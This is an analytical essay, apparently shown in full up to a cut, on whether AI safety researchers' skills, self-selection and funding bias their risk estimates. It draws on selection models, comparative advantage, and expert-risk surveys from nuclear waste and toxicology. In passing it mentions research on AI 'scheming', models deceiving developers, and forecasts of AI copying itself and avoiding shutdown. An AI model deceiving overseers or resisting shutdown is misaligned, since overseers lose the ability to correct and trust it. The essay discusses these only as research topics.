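# Do the Skills and Self-Selection of AI Safety Researchers Bias Their Views of AI Risk?

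## What the charge says and what would have to be true

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many people in the field trained in mathematics or computer science, and much of its early funding went to technical research. Much of that research concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Critics, including some inside the field, suspect that this background has biased the field's view of the danger. The charge is that AI safety researchers rate the problems they happen to be able to work on as the most serious.

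Suppose a mathematician decides at twenty-five to do something about the risks of AI. She can prove theorems about learning algorithms but can't negotiate a treaty, so she takes a job in alignment. She spends time with other alignment researchers and reads papers on how a system might come to pursue the wrong goal. Five years later, she believes that misalignment is the main danger from AI. According to the charge, her skills are part of the reason she believes this. But it may be that the arguments persuaded her, and would have persuaded her just as well if she had been a diplomat.

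### The dangers in question

Her answer refers to misaligned takeover, a catastrophe in which AI systems with unintended goals take control from humans. Official documents more often use the term "loss of control", which is a little wider. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, classes loss of control as a malfunction, separate from malicious use and systemic risks. It defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition for emergency planning. The definition doesn't require the systems to have goals of their own. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*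 (2025), comes closer to describing takeover because it includes misalignment, deception and power-seeking among the possible sources of the risk. Survey questions about loss of control and misaligned takeover therefore cover slightly different things.

Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm, such as with weapons or cyberattacks. Power concentration means a person or small group using AI to gain or entrench control over others, for example if a president replaced a reluctant army with obedient machines. In both cases, the AI may be doing exactly what its operator wants, so solving alignment would not remove these dangers. It could worsen them, because a system that reliably obeys is more useful to a tyrant.

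AI governance is research and practice on the laws, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. It can require technical skills, as when an engineer designs a way to check that a foreign data centre is complying with a treaty. Some people in the field use "governance" for everything about AI risk that isn't technical, which wrongly excludes work like this.

"Security" can mean information security, which protects models and data from theft and sabotage, or national and international security, which deals with war, weapons and rivalry between states. A computer scientist can move into information security without leaving her discipline, but to work on arms control she would have to learn a good deal of history, strategy and law. Neglect of arms control by AI safety researchers would therefore fit the charge, but if they also neglected information security, lack of skill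 would be a much less convincing explanation, and we would have to consider tastes, pay or beliefs.

### The lamp post and the hammer

The streetlight effect is now the usual name for searching where it is easy to look instead of where the answer is likely to be. The name comes from a joke that critics of a field's priorities often use. A policeman finds a drunk man searching for his keys under a streetlight. The man admits that he lost them in the park, but says he is looking here because this is where the light is. In *Joke*, a mailing-list post, the quotation researcher Garson O'Toole (2013) traced a version to the *Boston Herald* of 24 May 1924, in which the man dropped a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue and is looking for it in Copley Square. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan introduced the joke to the methodology of the social sciences in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964).

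Kaplan's book also contains the law of the instrument: a small boy given a hammer will find that everything he meets "needs pounding". Kaplan was writing about scientists, who he thought tend to frame problems so that solving them requires the techniques they are good at. The psychologist Abraham Maslow popularized the idea in *The Psychology of Science* (1966), where he wrote that someone whose only tool is a hammer is tempted "to treat everything as if it were a nail".

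The two images describe different mistakes, though people use them interchangeably. The drunk knows his keys are in the park but searches in the wrong place, while the boy with the hammer has a false belief about the world. An alignment researcher could make either mistake. She might think a dictator armed with AI is the greater danger, but study neural networks because they are what she understands. Or she might have come to see the danger itself as the kind of thing a theorem could fix.

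The drunk's behaviour isn't always foolish, either, since a search in the dark may find nothing. Noam Chomsky has used the joke to describe how science works in general, adding that science "has no other choice".

### Four claims

The charge as critics usually make it runs together four claims:

1. Composition: people in AI safety have mostly technical training.
2. Work: people, money and papers go to the problems that suit this training.
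3. Belief: researchers' views about which dangers are most probable follow their training too.
4. Funders: donors caused the technical lean, or deepened it.

Only the belief claim concerns bias in anyone's view of risk. The other three could all be true even if everyone in the field judged the risks accurately.

Suppose the mathematician gives misaligned takeover a 4% chance and an AI-enabled seizure of power an 8% chance. She estimates that a career in alignment would remove one millionth of the takeover risk, and that a career in constitutional law, for which she has no gift, would remove one ten-millionth of the risk of a seizure of power. Multiplying each probability by the fraction removed shows that the alignment career would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4 in 100 million and the legal career by 0.8 in 100 million. She would therefore do five times as much good in alignment, even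 though she thinks a seizure of power is twice as likely. Economists would say that she is following her comparative advantage, which means doing the work at which she is most useful, given what she and others could do instead.

If a field were made up of a thousand people like her, its headcounts and grant lists would show an overwhelming focus on alignment, even though nobody in it thought takeover was the most likely catastrophe. On these numbers, she would choose alignment unless she thought a seizure of power was more than ten times as likely as takeover. An observer can therefore infer very little from her job except that she thinks it is less than ten times as likely. One might still call this a bad way to staff a field, but the remedy would be to hire some constitutional lawyers rather than to correct anyone's beliefs.

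Work allocation is how people, money and papers are divided among problems. Risk allocation is how a person divides the total probability of AI catastrophe among its possible causes. Much of the argument about the field's supposed bias relies on inferring risk allocation from work allocation, and the example of the mathematician shows why that inference fails.

Even if someone measured risk allocation directly and found that technically trained people put more of the total on takeover, that would not establish the belief claim in the form critics intend. The causation could run the other way, since a student who is convinced that misaligned AI will kill everyone has a strong reason to study machine learning. Self-selection could also produce the result without anyone changing their mind, because people who find the takeover argument weak may never apply for the jobs (see the next section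 for a formal treatment). Technical people may also know something relevant that others don't. A structural engineer isn't biased just because she worries about a bridge more than commuters do. Estimates are biased only if they depart from what the evidence supports, which is hard to show for an event that has never happened.

### Who makes the charge

The critics differ in which of the four claims they make. In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, published *AI safety on whose terms?* in the journal *Science*. They called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit the dangers. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), a reading list with their essay at the top, explains that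 such an approach treats safety in practice as depending on both a technology's design and the social forces around it, including organisations, labour and power. Lazar and Nelson's argument is a complaint about research priorities, so it belongs with the work claim.

That autumn, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger, two professors at Edinburgh, came nearer to the belief claim in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*. The British government's Frontier AI Taskforce had just announced that it was hiring technical experts "at start-up speed". Vallor and Luger replied that narrow expertise has a record of missing harms. Car engineers fitted seat belts and crash-test dummies to the average male body, and women died at higher rates. Makers of pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, failed to ensure accurate readings on darker skin. Both examples show specialists overlooking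 a harm, so they don't bear on the main charge against alignment researchers, which is that they exaggerate one.

Later critics have applied the argument to the definition of safety itself. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) restates the case that purely technical expertise cannot replace sociotechnical expertise. *Whose Safety?* (2026) objects that the field's scope determines whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts merely as bias. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh objected that talk of extinction crowds out the safety and systems engineers who are already repairing today's brittle systems. Those engineers are as technical as anyone in alignment, so her objection can't be to technical training itself.

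The charge is milder from within effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that supplied much of AI safety's money and many of its people. In *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, Benjamin Todd (2024) summarised more than 25 conversations, most of them with senior managers and researchers. One theme was that the community was plausibly "somewhat too focused on risks from misalignment" compared with misuse or concentration of power. It is unclear whether "focused" refers to work or to belief, which is the distinction that matters most here. Todd did not attribute the focus to anyone's skills, and readers who replied to him gave reasons for it that were unrelated to skills. One expected most efforts against power concentration to backfire by spreading dangerous technology. Another could not see how humans would control a superintelligence at all, which they would have to do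 in order to misuse it.

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), alignment researcher John Wentworth applies the streetlight story to others in his field, arguing that they neglect the harder part of the technical problem.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) also describe a bias in belief, but they trace it to a different cause. Writing from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, they compare research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Those attempts collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace studied recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, and saw that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues worry that people who already fear rogue AI, and who mostly know one another, will read too much into a model's behaviour. They also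 take the risk seriously, and say that is why they want better experiments. If they are right, the field could overrate the risk of takeover even if its members had more varied training.

The funder claim appears in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2025), an article on how few and how closely linked the field's donors are. According to the article, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, attributes much of the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering neural networks) to the leadership of the AI company Anthropic and to associated grantmakers. His allegation is about which technical work donors favour, so it doesn't establish whether they favoured technical work over politics. Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, one of the donors the article discusses.

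Critics have their own specialities, which could bias them too. Vallor and Luger direct a programme that brings humanities scholars into AI research, and they recommend more work of that kind. Writing about Europe and military force, the historian Robert Kagan added a corollary to the law of the instrument, that people without a hammer don't want anything to look like a nail. A political theorist who finds power concentration more plausible than takeover is open to the same suspicion as the mathematician, and any fair test has to apply to both. However, *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025), which the alignment researchers Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger co-wrote, found considerable overlap in what the two sides want.

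### What could count as evidence

The composition claim is the easiest to check, using headcounts and surveys of what people studied. Checking the work claim requires publication and grant records, plus some evidence that skills explain the pattern. Researchers' own accounts of why they chose their problems can help show whether skills explain it, and so can cases in which someone changed fields. If technically trained people move into governance in large numbers once jobs appear there, their training was not much of a barrier.

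None of this tests the belief claim. Testing it requires asking people what probability they assign to each cause of AI risk, then comparing groups. Comparing technical and governance researchers within the field varies their training while holding membership roughly constant. Comparing alignment researchers with computer scientists outside the field does the reverse. If the outsiders think takeover is unlikely, a computing degree alone can't produce the belief that it is likely. The best test would be to question the same people before they trained and again some years afterwards. Studies of other sciences can show how strongly skills and funding sway expert judgement in general, but not that they have done so in AI safety.

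Testing the claim that funders caused the field's technical lean requires knowing when the large donors arrived and which applications they rejected. If the field already leaned technical before they arrived, they could have strengthened the lean but not caused it. The rejected applications matter because a list of grants would look the same whether a donor preferred mathematicians or only mathematicians applied.

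## How selection could bias a field's estimates without anyone reasoning badly

The belief claim could be true without anyone in AI safety being foolish or dishonest. A group's average estimate depends on who joins it as well as on how its members think, so a field could overrate a danger even if each member weighed the evidence with ordinary care. Recruitment alone could cause this in two ways. People might also join with sensible views that their work then changes.

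### When the unconvinced leave

Suppose 1,000 people hear a worthless argument that AI will probably take over. Its flaws are hard to see, so half of them find it interesting enough to hear more. Those 500 raise objections and get answers, and half of them drop out, leaving 250. After a third round, 125 remain. All of them believe the argument and know the replies to the usual objections. They can also truthfully say that everyone who has stuck with the subject agrees with them.

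The economist Philip Trammell described this filter in a blog post. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes the post at length on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. Trammell gave no figures, so the numbers above are only an illustration. In his model, an argument seems as strong as it really is, plus or minus a random error, and people carry on if it seems strong enough. If all 1,000 people had to sit through every round, 125 would still be convinced, but the other 875 would have heard the same case and rejected it.

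Trammell thought the effect more disturbing when the case is a long chain of plausible steps. Suppose 1,000 people start listening to a ten-step case, and at each step 80% accept it and go on to the next. Then 134 people hear the tenth step and 107 accept it. So 80% of the people who have heard the whole case believe it, but they are only 11% of those who started. Any sceptic the believers meet will have rejected a step that 80% of its listeners accepted. The believers will think the objection weak, and most people who have considered that step will agree.

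This is not evidence against the argument, because a good argument would go through the same filter. If 70% of listeners had stayed at each of the three rounds, 343 would remain, and they would be just as unanimous as the 125. The number who left would help to distinguish the two cases, but nobody records it.

So far the filter has nothing to do with skills, but it would produce a technical field if technical people were more patient with abstract arguments. If 60% of mathematicians and 50% of lawyers stay at each of three rounds, 1,000 of each will yield 216 mathematicians and 125 lawyers. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, provides a hint of such a difference among 22 people with sharply opposed views of the danger. The worried participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that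 such arguments were much use for forecasting. Rosenberg and colleagues leave the question of whether professional training explains the difference for future research.

Believers often reply that sceptics haven't read the literature. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, complains that many commentators on AI safety seem unaware of it. If Trammell is right, we would expect this, and it would prove little, since people who leave after the first round never see the later literature. The LessWrong user Raemon made a better point in a reply to Noosphere89. Raemon had been slow to accept the case for AI risk because clever people can argue convincingly for false things. He came round over four years, partly by reading critics who had engaged with the case but seemed not to understand its main points. Noosphere89 agreed that bad replies are some evidence for an argument, but thought the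 filter was so hard to remove that the evidence is slight. The ten-step example suggests why, since believers would find most objections weak even if the conclusion were false. Sceptics who think the subject is silly also have little reason to spend years improving the case against it.

Another LessWrong user, 1a3orn, pointed out that a bad early step in an argument can reduce criticism of the later steps. Advance-fee fraudsters may send implausible emails on purpose so that only credulous people reply. Similarly, a movement whose first argument puts people off will get fewer objections to its second and third, whether or not anyone intended this.

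Rosenberg and colleagues ran one of two projects that came close to testing what happens when people who might have left hear more of the arguments. They had 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), spend eight weeks on the question with 11 worried experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it. By the end, both sides could summarise each other's arguments well, but the median sceptic's probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 had only gone from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worried expert's had fallen from 25% to 20%. A failure to engage therefore cannot explain why these sceptics stayed sceptical. But the organisers had recruited people who already disagreed strongly, so the result is a poor guide to what a randomly chosen person would conclude.

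The other project used ordinary Americans but gave them much less to read. The main poll in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* showed each participant one short argument. Estimates of the chance that AI would destroy or disempower humanity rose by about 1.3 points on average, with 20% of people raising their estimates and 15% lowering them. In an earlier, much smaller round that also showed counterarguments, three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. These results are roughly what one would expect if the arguments did little to persuade people who hadn't sought them out, although a paragraph is not the whole case, and the pollsters called the exercise "small and scrappy".

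Selection can also bias estimates downward. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has a reason not to spend a career making it more capable, so a survey of AI researchers may miss some of the most worried people. Kestin and Soares (2026) raise this possibility in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which compares AI researchers with the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Before the talk, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was around 50%. AI researchers had given a median of 5% to a similar question in 2023. Both groups were self-selected, the audience by attending a talk about that book and the researchers by choosing to build AI, so neither figure shows what a neutral person would think.

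How well people know the arguments does not settle the matter either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that the least concerned also knew the least about safety research. A filter would produce this pattern, but so would a sound argument that only some of the experts had learned. The pattern was missing in Kestin and Soares's audience, where people who knew the subject well gave much the same estimates before the talk as people who didn't. This is evidence against a filter with many late rounds, but it is weak because it comes from 89 people who were all interested enough to attend.

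### When people join because of a high estimate

Selection can also act directly on people's estimates, and then skills matter from the start. Suppose misaligned takeover and power concentration each have a true probability of 10%, which nobody knows. Each person honestly estimates each risk at either 5% or 15%, with equal probability and independently of everything else, so the population is right on average. Technical people can help prevent only takeover, and they join the field if they put its probability at 15%. Political people can help prevent only power concentration, and they join if they put that at 15%.

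| Group | Average estimate, takeover | Average estimate, power concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Technical people who joined | 15% | 10% |
| Technical people who stayed out | 5% | 10% |
| Political people who joined | 10% | 15% |
| Political people who stayed out | 10% | 5% |

If 80% of the field's members are technical, their average estimate for takeover is 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 10% = 14%. For power concentration it is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 15% = 11%. On average, the field's members rate takeover as more likely, although the two risks are equally likely.

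One remedy would be to recruit political people until they made up half the field, or to give their answers more weight. Both averages would then be 12.5%, which would remove the tilt towards takeover but leave both estimates a quarter too high, because every member joined with a high estimate of at least one of the two risks. Correcting that as well would require asking the people who stayed out, whose estimates are too low by the same amount. A more varied intake would therefore fix the problem described by critics who say the field worries about the wrong AI risk, but not the one described by critics who say it exaggerates AI risk altogether.

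The tilt in this example is small. Four in five members are technical, yet takeover makes up only 56% of the total risk in the field's estimates, and it would make up only 60% if every member were technical. People's estimates would have to vary much more for this mechanism to produce a field that worried about almost nothing except takeover, and they may well do so. Suppose nine people in ten put takeover at 1% and the tenth puts it at 91%. The average is still 10%, but if only the worried tenth join, technical members will average 91% on takeover and still only 10% on power concentration.

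Actual estimates do have a long upper tail. According to Kestin and Soares, the AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% in 2023 had a mean of 16.2%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue, in the words of their essay's title, that *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. If they are right, the estimates contain plenty of error that selection could turn into bias, and the low estimates of people outside the field deserve as little trust as the high estimates of people inside it.

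The underlying effect is familiar in economics. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, showed that a rational person who picks the action she thinks most likely to succeed will tend to pick one whose chances she has overrated. Decision analysts call a close relative of this the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's curse*, a wiki entry, gives a simple example from the paper that introduced the idea. Three options are each worth zero, and the estimate of each option's value has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The option that looks best will seem to be worth about 0.85 on average. titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, applies the curse to choosing among good causes, as many recruits to AI safety have done.

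*Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, by Daniel Feiler, Jordan Tong and Anastasia Ivantsova, tested whether people allow for the effect and found that they mostly don't. In one experiment, described in Tuck School of Business' *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, participants looked at listings of recently sold houses, chose the one they thought had sold for the most, and estimated its price. Their estimates were too high compared with those they made for single houses assigned at random. The overestimates were worse when the options were close in value, when there were many of them, and when people had less information, and people have very little information when they compare the probabilities of catastrophes that have never happened.

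Someone who understood the problem could correct for it. Bidders at an auction can lower their bids because they know the winner is often whoever overvalued the item most. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that sufficiently rational people can make such adjustments without talking to one another. In the example above, a technical recruit who learned that half her peers had put the chance of takeover at 5%, for reasons as good as hers, should move her own estimate to 10%.

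She may not accept that their reasons are as good. Robert Aumann proved that rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same prior (the probability they assign before seeing any evidence) and have common knowledge of one another's conclusions. Van den Steen's result is about people with different priors, who can go on disagreeing however carefully they reason. Whether the members of a field with inflated estimates have made a mistake therefore depends on whether there is a prior they all ought to share, and it is hard to say what that prior would be for an event without precedent.

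### When beliefs follow the job

Suppose a recruit takes an alignment job because she likes the mathematics. She gives takeover and power concentration a 10% chance each. Her new colleagues' average estimate for takeover is 20%, and they rarely discuss power concentration. She thinks they know more than she does, so each year she closes a fifth of the gap between her estimate and theirs. After five years, her estimate is 16.7% for takeover and still 10% for power concentration. If she had joined a department of political theorists who worried more about power concentration and rarely discussed takeover, her estimate for power concentration would have risen instead.

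A researcher can sensibly learn from better-informed colleagues. She goes wrong only if she treats their views as independent when most of those views come from the same few papers, because she then counts the same opinion many times. There is some sign that peers influence people's views in this debate. When Rosenberg and colleagues looked for future events that would change participants' minds, one of the most informative for both sides of the debate was whether their own peers had changed theirs.

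Familiarity could have the same effect even without the influence of colleagues. People tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily think of an example, and someone whose job is to devise ways for a model to deceive its developers has many examples. Exposure to the arguments does change some people's views. In Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, essays about AI risk made readers modestly more concerned, and about two-thirds of the effect remained after a month. At the Harvard event, which took about an hour, people with little prior knowledge raised their estimates by 12 points on average. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. If exposure at work has a similar effect, most of the change should come early in a career. But the audience answered right after a persuasive talk, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that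 some may have felt pressure to give higher numbers.

Motivated reasoning, or finding reasons for what one would like to believe, is a fault in reasoning, unlike the other two. In *Three Biases That Made Me Believe in AI Risk*, a mathematician and computer scientist described their own experience of it. The author's skills already brought money, fun and respect, so they lacked only "cosmic significance", which work on preventing extinction seemed to offer. The author called this "fertile ground for motivated reasoning". They had only been considering a career in AI safety, so wanting a job can distort someone's beliefs before they start it.

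Motives can also push estimates down. An engineer with shares in an AI company would rather not think her work could kill people, and hardly anyone wants to believe their children will die young. It isn't obvious whether the motives pushing estimates up or down are stronger across the field.

### The innocent explanation

A field can devote most of its effort to alignment without any of this happening. The mathematician in the previous section chose alignment because she was better at it, and her reasoning generalizes. Suppose two equally bad catastrophes, A and B, have probabilities p_A and p_B, and a person could remove fractions e_A and e_B of those risks. She should work on A whenever p_A × e_A is greater than p_B × e_B. Someone five times as effective on A should work on A even if B is three times as likely, because she will do five-thirds as much good there as she would on B.

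Fields with opposite beliefs can therefore divide their work in the same way. Imagine two fields of 100 people, each with 80 who are five times as effective on A and 20 who are five times as effective on B. If everyone in the first field thinks B is three times as likely as A, 80 will work on A and 20 on B. If everyone in the second thinks A is three times as likely as B, the split will be the same, even though the two fields disagree about the relative likelihood by a factor of nine. The choice of one person who is equally good at both, such as a programmer with a law degree, would reveal more than the choices of 100 specialists because, pay and taste aside, it depends only on which problem that person thinks is worse.

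This argument has two weaknesses as a defence of the field's priorities. One is that the benefit of adding another researcher falls as a field grows, because the early researchers usually take the easiest gains. If crowding cut the value of another alignment researcher by more than 40%, the person in the example would be less than three times as effective on A and should switch to B.

The other weakness is that "five times as effective" is an estimate, and people choose careers in which they expect to succeed. By Van den Steen's reasoning, they will tend to have overrated their chances. If the true ratio is two, the same person should be working on B. A field could judge every danger accurately and still put too many people on alignment because its members overestimated what they could achieve there. A survey of risk estimates would not reveal this error.

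### What would tell the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about what people believe, and about when they come to believe it.

| Explanation | Technical and governance researchers | Outsiders with the same training | Change after entry | More money for one problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconvinced people leave | Similar, if the same argument recruited both | Lower estimates | Little | Estimates fall if pay attracts the unconvinced |
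| High estimates lead people to join | Each group higher on its own risk | Lower on the risk matching their training, similar on the other | None | Estimates fall if pay attracts the unconvinced |
| Beliefs follow the job | Each group higher on its own risk, more so with experience | Similar to new recruits | Estimates for one's own risk rise | Estimates rise as recruits settle in |
| Comparative advantage alone | Similar | Similar | None | People move, estimates stay the same |

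A gap between the views of technical and governance researchers would show that comparative advantage is not the only factor. To tell whether they held those views before they were hired or acquired them afterwards, the survey would also have to record how long each person had been in the field.

Comparing alignment researchers with equally trained outsiders is most useful if both groups rate more than one danger. Suppose computer scientists outside the field give much lower estimates than alignment researchers for takeover, but similar ones for power concentration. That would fit people joining the field because they have a high estimate of the risk they can work on. If the outsiders' estimates are lower for both, an earlier disagreement is more likely, perhaps over whether AI will become powerful enough to cause either. People who dropped the subject at the first round of selection would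 show this second pattern.

To find out whether the job changes people's estimates of AI risk, one could compare applicants who narrowly got a place on a training programme with applicants who narrowly missed one. Both groups were worried enough to apply, so they should start out with similar views. If estimates then rose only in the accepted group, work in the field would be the likely cause. One could also study people who change specialities, provided they moved because of something like a layoff and not because they had already changed their minds.

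If funding influences a field's estimates, the timing of changes in those estimates should show it. Suppose a field has 1,000 technical people who put the chance of AI takeover at 15%, and another 1,000 join for the salary, with an average estimate of 10%. The field's average immediately falls to 12.5%. If working in the field changes people's beliefs, the average should rise again over the next few years as the newcomers adopt their colleagues' views. The initial fall won't appear if funders hire only people who already agree with them. Funding also tends to grow when AI is in the news, which could raise everyone's estimates, so a fair test would track outsiders over the same years.

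A rise after entry could still mean that people had learned something true. The best way to check is to compare people's forecasts with what happens. Participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' project made a set of forecasts that allow this, most of which will resolve by 2030. One of the most important was whether evaluators would find that AI systems had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The results will show which side understood the near future better, though Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much that should increase trust in its estimates for 2100.

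## What other sciences show about skills, funding and judgements of risk

Social scientists have surveyed experts from many disciplines about the dangers of nuclear waste and industrial chemicals. The results give some idea of how much an expert's opinion of a risk varies with training and employer. Other researchers have measured how scientists choose their topics and what it costs to make them change. These studies are stronger, but they concern what scientists do and provide little evidence of what they believe.

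### Discipline and employer

In 1990, Colorado and New Mexico were in the middle of a political fight over federal nuclear waste. *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, by Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, compared the views of five groups in the two states. One group was scientists, randomly sampled from members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) in fields from physics to medicine. About two-thirds of those contacted replied, giving 1,011 responses.

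People rated the risk at each stage from producing nuclear energy to storing the waste permanently. They also rated, from 1 to 10, how critical it was for the government to reduce the risk from radioactive waste and from each of six other hazards, including handguns, saccharin and downhill skiing. The last column below is the rating for radioactive waste minus the average rating for the other six.

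| Group | See "extreme" or "a lot of" risk in permanent storage | Urgency of reducing the risk from radioactive waste | Urgency relative to six other hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 25% | 7.66 | 2.55 |
| State legislators | 27% | 7.30 | 2.73 |
| Members of business associations | 35% | 7.73 | 3.11 |
| General public | 56% | 8.45 | 3.25 |
| Members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group | 69% | 9.23 | 3.28 |

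Scientists were less than half as likely as the public to see a lot of risk in permanent storage. The last column helps to show why the groups differ. Sierra Club members thought radioactive waste more urgent than the public did, but they rated the other hazards higher by almost the same amount, so they seem to have been more worried in general. Scientists rated the other hazards about as high as the public did, so their lower concern was mostly specific to nuclear waste. In AI safety, it would help to know whether alignment researchers who give a high probability of misaligned takeover are also unusually worried about pandemics and asteroids.

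*Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) compared disciplines in what appears to be the same sample of 1,011. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists in universities and in state or local government saw more risk than those who worked for federal organisations or private laboratories, or as business consultants. Pew Research Center later asked AAAS members about building more nuclear power plants and found a similar split between disciplines. Overall, 65% were in favour, compared with 45% of the public, and physicists and engineers were more strongly in favour than other specialists.

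Training is one possible explanation. A physicist knows how much shielding a container needs, and a biologist knows what radiation does to tissue, so each may focus on the part of the problem they understand. Students who dislike nuclear technology may also avoid the departments that teach it. Values probably matter too. Life scientists saw more environmental risk in general, and objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who hadn't consented. A biologist who says that a waste site poses "a lot of risk" may partly mean that the people living nearby didn't agree to it.

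A group's opinions can also differ for reasons unrelated to its discipline. *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* reports that men saw substantially less nuclear risk than women, and that differences in scientific training did not explain the gap. The effects of sex and field were additive, with women and life scientists seeing more risk. Anyone who compares a mostly male discipline with a more balanced one therefore has to separate the two effects before attributing a difference in opinion to the discipline.

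*Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, surveyed 170 members of the Society of Toxicology and 262 members of the public in Portland, Oregon. (The full article came out in 1992, when Neil's surname was Kraus.) The toxicologists were much less worried about chemicals, often with good reason. The Portland residents paid little attention to dose, so fewer than half of them recognised that exposure to a carcinogen does not make a person likely to get cancer. Some of the gap between experts and the public therefore came from the experts' greater knowledge.

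This less easily explains why toxicologists disagreed with one another. Those in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. Only 22% of industry toxicologists agreed that evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably certain that it will cause cancer in humans, compared with 49% of academics and 53% of government employees. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated the question in Canada for *Intuitive Toxicology II* and found a smaller gap in the same direction, with 42% of industry toxicologists agreeing, compared with 58% of academics and 56% of government employees.

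When Slovic and colleagues asked whether an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, 68% of the industry toxicologists agreed, almost the same share as in the other two groups. The groups differed only when the test had found cancer. We would expect this from motivated reasoning, since people whose employers make chemicals trusted the method until it gave an unwelcome result.

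But something other than bias could explain the gap. Industry toxicologists had more experience of human data and product testing, and may have seen more chemicals that harm rats without harming customers. The Canadian groups were also small, with 37 to 60 people each, so the Canadian gap alone could easily be due to chance. Slovic and colleagues think the effect is real, since it appeared in both countries, but say more research is needed to find its cause.

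They also tested how toxicologists read evidence. The 150 Canadian respondents all read the same summary of four studies of a chemical in rats and mice, and judged how strongly each study showed that the chemical caused cancer. Only eight people agreed with the official expert panel on all four. Those who judged the evidence to be stronger also tended to see a high risk from nuclear power plants. The relationship was modest, but views on nuclear power have no obvious bearing on how to interpret tumour data from rodents. Even trained people looking at the same data seem to be influenced by a general sense of how dangerous the world is.

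These surveys make it plausible that training and employers affect how AI safety researchers judge risk, but the direction of the effect is unclear. The people closest to making a technology mostly saw less danger in it. If that holds for AI, engineers who build AI systems will tend to give lower risk estimates than other people. Alignment researchers are harder to predict. They are close to the technology, like nuclear engineers, but they study the harm it could do, like radiation biologists. Some work for charities that exist because of the danger, and others for companies that sell the product. Depending on the comparison, one could predict that they rate the risk of takeover too low or too high.

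The surveys also don't show that any group misjudged a probability. They used the phrases "some risk" and "a lot of risk", which people may interpret differently, and did not compare the answers with the number of people harmed. If physicists and biologists mean the same thing by these phrases and still disagree on average, at least one group must be wrong, but the surveys don't show which. AI surveys that use percentages avoid this ambiguity, but there is even less to check their answers against.

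### Genes that everyone already studies

Researchers' choice of topic is easier to measure than their beliefs, because it leaves a record of papers and grants. Biologists pay very little attention to most of the more than 19,000 human genes that code for proteins. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, combined data from 36 sources to find out why.

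Stoeger and colleagues first tried to predict how many papers there were about each of 12,948 genes from 430 physical, chemical and biological features, without using anything about the gene's role in disease. The predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual one, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Nearly all of the prediction's accuracy came from fifteen features, including the length of the gene, how much of its product is present in common tissues, and whether that product dissolves easily. Biologists had already suspected that these features made a gene easier to study with older methods. When the researchers added the number of papers on related genes in other species, such as mice and flies, the correlation rose to 0.87.

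Biologists also kept concentrating on the genes they had studied early. The 16% of genes they had written about by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015, long after the Human Genome Project had mapped the rest. By then, the original obstacles to studying the other genes were often gone. Some data that could have guided an experiment already existed for 83% of the genes that had never been the subject of a full paper.

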